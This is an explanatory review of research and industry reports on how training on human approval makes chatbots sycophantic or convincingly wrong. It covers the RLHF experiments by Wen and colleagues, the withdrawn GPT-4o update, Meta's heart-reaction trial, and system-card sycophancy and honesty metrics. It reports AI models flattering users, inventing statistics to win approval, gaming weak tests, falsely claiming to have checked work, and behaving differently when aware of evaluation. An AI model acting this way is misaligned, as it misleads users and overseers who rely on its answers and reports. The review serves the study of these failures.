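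Forbidding ties could be worse, because the other 65% of raters would have to choose on some other basis. If the warmer reply was the less sound one and 60% of them picked it, the sounder reply would win only 47% of all comparisons. Tuning would then multiply the odds of the less sound reply by about 3, although most raters who saw a difference in trustworthiness preferred the sounder one.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

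Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertive writing makes factual errors harder to notice. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden style instructions. One instruction asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive text, and another for "cautious, defensive and uncertain" text. Crowdworkers then marked the outputs for factual errors and other faults.

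The instructions could have changed the real number of errors as well as the tone, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves and used their own labels as the standard. They found more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones.

Crowdworkers wrongly reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs written without a style instruction. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious outputs, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs under the cautious instruction.

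Hosking and colleagues admit that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Their experiment may also have changed more than assertiveness, since a "defensive" text can be unpleasant to read for other reasons. They measured assertiveness with human ratings and used a sentiment classifier as an automatic stand-in. If assertive text also tends to be more positive, some of the effect could come from positive tone.

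Other results suggest that raters' overall impressions affect their judgements of fact. The researchers sometimes showed an output next to a prompt it hadn't been written for. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these mismatched outputs, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

Overall quality ratings weren't very sensitive to factual errors either. In an experiment with 900 outputs, one group marked errors and another rated quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the style experiment, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

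Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose outputs got the same quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### What a model knows and what its readers believe

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

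The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. As in the LACIE results, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be right, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This overconfidence is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions selected for it. Readers who based their expectations on easier questions would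 look overconfident here. The selection of questions doesn't explain why readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and its explanation (long, short or none). The wording strongly affected readers' confidence in an answer, which was much lower when the answer began "I am not sure".

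Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. Yet the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their separation of the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence could help readers judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as those where the model was unsure and said so. For these responses, readers' confidence was better calibrated and a better guide to which answers were right. This selection simulates a more honest model, but no participant used one. People who talked to such a model for weeks might learn to take its wording more seriously, or they might stop noticing it.

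Participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subject, also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Following the model was therefore sensible even for people who doubted it, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how much they trusted it.

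### Training on human approval

These experiments used instructions to change an answer's style. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model for human approval would make its wrong answers more convincing, even if no one asked for that.

For the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had fooled the most people in an earlier study. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to imitate human answers and arguments, then trained it further with PPO. The reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments in one version and on Chatbot Arena votes in another.

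For programming, the model had to write a Python program that would pass a full set of tests, 34 on average. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how evaluators checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two human evaluators.

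People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each output and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
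|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The invented rater in the visa example noticed 30% of errors, almost exactly the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected after the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

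The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If correctness stayed constant, accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and the number of mistaken judgements, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers mistakes. The increase in accepted wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and mistaken judgements. For programs, this is about 14 points, which is the entire rise in approval. For questions with the reward based on judgements of arguments, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, and acceptance of right answers fell by about 5.

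Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the overall increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The outputs suggest how the training worked. Both the original and the trained question-answering models made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs often passed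 all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

### How far the result extends

The time limits matter most for question answering. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In three minutes, evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of it, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The experiment didn't test longer limits, so it can't show whether careful readers would be misled as often. It is more informative about hurried evaluation, which is common. Wen and colleagues note that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it.

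However, giving raters more time might not prevent the problem. The first reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, but hurried evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from the language model trained with it.

The programming result applies more narrowly, because its reward contained no human judgements and a program could earn full marks while failing every difficult test. A developer with the full test set would presumably use it in training. The experiment shows what happens when training checks are as weak as a busy person's, which is a realistic worry for tasks that have no full test set.

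When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people much less. The flawed rewards therefore probably caused the problem, since the same models and training method could produce real improvement. However, all the models had about 7 billion parameters, and being right might be an easier way for a more capable model to gain approval.

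The evaluators' stated confidence deserves less weight than their verdicts because the payments rewarded overstating it. On programs, a correct judgement paid \$9 at 100% confidence and \$4 at 75%, while a wrong one paid \$1 at 100% and \$2 at 75%. "Unsure" paid \$2 either way. A student with no idea whether a program worked would earn \$5 on average by claiming certainty, \$3 by claiming 75% and \$2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

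### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike questions about a reading passage or a program, a request for advice about a quarrel often has no correct answer, and the person asking has a stake in the verdict. Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with any particular claim. Their 2025 preprint reports two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment and brings the total to 2,405 people.

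In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply had a warm, informal style, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

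In the remaining experiment, 800 people each had an eight-exchange conversation with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirming replies than after disapproving ones. The trust scale runs from 0 to 7, and the other scales run from 1 to 7.

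| Measure | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After disapproving replies, 75% of the messages included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after affirming replies.

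So participants gave more trust to the replies that, at least in the Reddit disputes, were wrong about the situation. They didn't seem to notice the bias. In the preprint, they described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

The effect on people's judgement was also two to four times as large as the effect on trust, and a difference in trust didn't always come with a difference in judgement. Participants who believed that a reply came from a person reported 1.09 points more moral trust and 0.56 points more performance trust in it than those who believed it came from an AI, but the reply's supposed source made no significant difference to how much it changed their view of the dispute. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same trust questionnaire and reached the conclusion in its title.

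The experiments have no neutral condition, so the differences may arise partly because people trust a chatbot less when it calls their behaviour unjustified, not because they trust a flattering one more. The researchers report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. In the live chat, nobody had independently judged the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. In those cases, the model that condemned them would have been the less trustworthy one.

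### When warmth or agreement costs trust

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones in discussions of opinions. People trusted the ordinary chatbot most, with an average of 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the objective version. Making the chatbot more sycophantic didn't raise trust, but the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, according to the paper.

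Other evidence also casts doubt on the idea that trust simply rises with agreement. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied replies from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants noticed the increase in sycophancy, but their trust did not change linearly with it, and perceived warmth stopped rising at the higher levels. An experiment that compares only two levels could miss such patterns.

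*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates sycophancy into parts that relate differently to trust. Trust correlated negatively with obsequiousness (−0.26 and −0.34 in two sets of results), positively with excitement (0.24 and 0.25), and hardly at all with uncritical agreement. These are correlations between people's ratings, so they don't show that obsequiousness lowered trust. People who already distrusted a chatbot may have been quicker to call it obsequious.

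The experiment on style by Cheng and colleagues fits this picture to some extent. By the preprint's estimates, a warm, informal style raised moral trust by about 0.4 points when the reply disapproved of the user, but lowered it by about 0.2 when the reply took her side. The drop is small and may be due to chance. The estimated interaction between style and the reply's stance is −0.63 in the preprint and −0.57 in the journal version. Warmth may make criticism seem better intentioned and agreement seem more like flattery.

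In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of whether people check a chatbot's answers, only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained themselves. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four counted it against, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". By contrast, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which warmth influenced trust more than competence did, and nudged people to accept an AI's answers when they were very uncertain.

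The evidence that warmth or agreement lowers trust is thus weaker than the evidence from Cheng's experiments that people trust a chatbot more when it sides with them. But the weaker evidence does suggest that people penalise flattery when they recognise it. A reward model that learned from trust ratings like those in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* would probably discourage fawning and encourage enthusiasm, but do little to discourage uncritical agreement. For example, a chatbot trained with that reward model might stop telling the woman with the visa application that her question was brilliant, but still tell her to book the flights.

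## What happened in deployed chatbots

People in the advice experiments trusted a chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it took their side. A company that trains its chatbot on users' reactions may therefore teach it to take their side. Something like this seems to have happened with a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Meta tested a reward based on heart reactions in a live trial and published the numbers.

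### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and the programmer Willison called it "relatively thin" in a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Most of the detail comes from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025.

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one updated model. It trains the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the replies. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies in ChatGPT. According to the earlier post, OpenAI intended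 the update to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A sentiment classifier might well have scored a reply that echoed a user's anger as negative, so a check for excessive cheerfulness could have missed much of the problem. The post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum complained that the model called users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

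By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

| Check before launch | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
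| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a launch, but these mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. No launch test tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite its testers' unease because the test results were good and users had liked it, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

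The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured some of the same reactions that training had rewarded. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will pass a test that counts thumbs-up ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with their hired raters.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knows what it put into the update, what its tests showed and why the company launched it. The restored version's more balanced behaviour is also good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which change did.

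In the May post, OpenAI's "early assessment" is that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a general effect. In its earlier post, the company said more bluntly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

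Neither post reports training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious test. They also don't give the weight of that reward or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. The episode therefore fits the theory of biased feedback but doesn't confirm that the thumbs reward was the main cause.

The theory does show how separately tested changes could fail in combination. Suppose the existing rewards score sycophantic replies 0.7 points below honest ones, and each of three changes raises the sycophantic replies' relative score by 0.3. The starting model is sycophantic in 10% of replies, and $\beta$ is 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

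| Changes included | Reward gap | Sycophantic replies after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | 0.01% |
| Any one | −0.4 | 0.2% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 4% |
| All three | +0.2 | 45% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see almost no sycophancy. This is only one possible explanation, because some of OpenAI's changes, such as fresher data, may not have affected the model through the reward.

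OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an opt-in testing phase and said it would announce even subtle updates. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That would help the woman with the late visa application, who finds out within about a month that the advice was bad. It would help less with a quarrel, since a person may never learn that the chatbot was wrong to encourage them not to apologise.

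### Meta's trial of heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is more informative because it had a control group. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, defined as still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after the first visit. A 10-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and two weeks is a short period. Retention also doesn't show whether the advice was right, since the visa applicant who was told "Go ahead, you'll be fine!" could have given that reply a heart and still been using the chatbot when the visa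 was refused.

They then trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million conversations in which they had raised the share of replies with a heart to 10%. The data contain no pairs of replies to the same prompt, so the model can do well partly by detecting the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts, such as companionship, without being able to predict which reply would earn one. On new conversations, it scored replies with a heart above replies without one 85% of the time, but that figure reflects both abilities.

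Han and colleagues tested whether unpaired data were good enough by keeping one random reply from each pair in Anthropic's Helpful data. Accuracy at ranking replies fell by only 3%. The test was easier than the real task, because choosing the replies at random meant that the prompt gave no clue to the reply's label. Better support comes from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, for which the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to win hearts, so the correlation didn't show what would happen when a chatbot was optimised for them.

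### What won the hearts

For the trial, the researchers tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. They assigned users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
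| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The increases in hearts were 9.7% and 28%. The significance tests treat every prompt as independent, but the researchers randomised users, and some users surely give hearts much more often than others. The true margins of error are therefore probably wider than published. The 9.7% increase would become non-significant if the margins were 10% wider, while the 28% increase would remain significant unless the margins tripled.

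Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but barely changed in length. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. In one comparison, a chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

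A user who gives a heart at the end of a conversation may be thanking the chatbot for all of it, but the reward model attributes the heart to the last reply, which makes saying goodbye sooner look like an improvement. This effect can't explain most of the increase in hearts. Even if each added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, an extra 2.1% of replies with the word would raise hearts by only about 2%. The more cheerful tone is a likelier cause of the rest, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

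The reported helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive version. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, but the differences between scores can be interpreted. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they imply that raters would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The loss is small on a typical prompt but could be large on a few.

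Users tended to give hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to be useful only for tone or style. Their published measures of the three versions cover helpfulness, safety and hearts, but not accuracy. This omission is important because the trial can't show whether the happier tone came with more errors, as it did in the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

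### How Meta limited the damage

The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counter this bias. They used a separate set of prompts for each reward and tried several weights for the heart reward. They judged that the moderate weight gave a good balance, with more hearts and only a small loss of helpfulness.

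For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores highly on helpfulness. A helpfulness model should give "bye" a high score at the end of a conversation but not in every turn. This seems better than adding the two scores, because charm could no longer make up for a reply being useless. It still depends on the helpfulness model detecting what is wrong with a reply.

Han and colleagues found the "bye" habit by reading replies, a method they say doesn't scale. It worked because a misplaced goodbye, unlike most sycophantic agreement, is obvious to any reader.

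### Why developers still want warmth

Despite these results, OpenAI and Meta both give reasons to consider how users feel, as well as accuracy, in training. OpenAI says that the default personality deeply affects how people experience and trust ChatGPT, and it wants the model to be supportive and respectful as well as useful. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and a correct but curt reply may not help them. Han and colleagues at Meta argue that expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, and that the real objective is to give those users "utility, delight, and trust". Retaining users also matters commercially, which gives a company a reason to favour warmth even where it doesn't benefit the user.

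Critics worry mostly about that last case. Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports a warning from Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, that tuning models to please people can produce dangerous behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* was prompted by a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot sent them "spiraling". These individual cases show that serious harm is possible, but they don't show how common it is. OpenAI itself lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns about the April update.

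Users also object when a model seems unaccommodating. 4o4 AI, summarising a digest by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that some people disliked the personality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its reluctance to follow instructions from users it perceived as rude. Anthropic had reported that this model was less sycophantic than its predecessors. But the release also had bugs and odd refusals, so the complaints are not clear evidence that people missed being flattered.

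Letting users choose a tone could resolve part of this conflict, and after the rollback OpenAI promised several default personalities. It argued that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A setting also distinguishes a preference for a tone from a judgment of accuracy better than a thumbs-up does, because the user chooses the tone before seeing a reply. But the choice is harmless only if the warm version is as accurate as the others, which users can't check from a settings menu.

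### Sycophancy in system cards

Developers publish their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's cards include sycophancy scores from automated audits, in which language models conduct and grade test conversations. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary reductions in sycophancy for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

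These figures are relative, so a 75% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of replies to 10%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. The captions in MarketNews' *Protecting the wellbeing of our users*, a repost of Anthropic's article, state that its charts show relative performance, not absolute rates.

Another kind of test asks a question with a false premise, such as "How many days after the deadline does the visa office accept applications?" Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 challenged 77.2% of false premises. This is an absolute rate, so it is easier to interpret. The model did not challenge the premise in more than a fifth of cases. Testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour before launch also found that the model still gave in when users pushed back.

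ThePrint reports that Anthropic also studied real conversations with Claude, a million sampled at random and 100,000 more from user feedback, and used the findings to improve the training of Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shows reduced sycophancy but faces subagent refusals* says that Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Real conversations contain situations that a test designer might not think of, but a developer that trains a model to fix the problems it found should expect the largest improvement on those same problems.

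### Honesty and warmth

The card for Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, treats honesty as several properties, including asserting only what the model believes, expressing suitable uncertainty and not creating false impressions. Mythos Preview pushed back on 80.0% of false premises and scored 95.4% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy because a model could be sincerely mistaken and still count as honest.

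OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests that bear on trustworthiness:

- In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, OpenAI counts false reports, such as a claim to have checked something. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting.
- When a task needs a web search and the search tool is unavailable, OpenAI counts how often the model fails to admit it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often.
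- OpenAI also reruns conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

The test of flagged errors uses real conversations, but it over-represents mistakes that users can easily notice. OpenAI also counts every error in the new reply, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The card also deducts points for length on OpenAI's health tests, because long answers tend to score higher. This correction lowers Astra's score on the version for clinicians from 68.2 to 64.7. A similar correction for warmth would also be useful wherever human or automated judges favour a friendly manner.

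Measurements of warmth itself are harder to find. The Mythos Preview card describes the model's personality through the impressions of Anthropic staff, which are meant as illustration, not evidence, according to the summary *Section 7*. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, one harmful consequence of warmth, by having simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model. In these tests, Astra complied with OpenAI's policy more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

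Anthropic also measures the opposite of sycophancy, which it calls "wet blanket" responses: replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy and hallucination improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6, while wet-blanket responses increased slightly. *FIGS* reports a similar trade-off when models were prompted to put accuracy first.

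### How far to trust the cards

Companies decide which tests to publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages, and complains that both mention tests without giving the results. A longer card is not necessarily better evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he objects that most of that model's card is Claude evaluating Claude. A judge may overlook faults it shares with the model being tested, so outside judges and questions with known answers would make the sycophancy scores more convincing.

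Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 shows significantly more awareness of being tested than earlier Anthropic models. Apollo's tests concerned deception and sabotage, so they don't show that sycophancy scores are too low. This problem is less likely to affect conversations with real users, so OpenAI's A/B figures for GPT-5 are valuable even though they are preliminary.

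What users experience depends on the system prompt as well as on training. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt on its own website. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o was also a new system prompt. Developers who build products on a model write their own prompts, so their users may get different behaviour from the same trained model.
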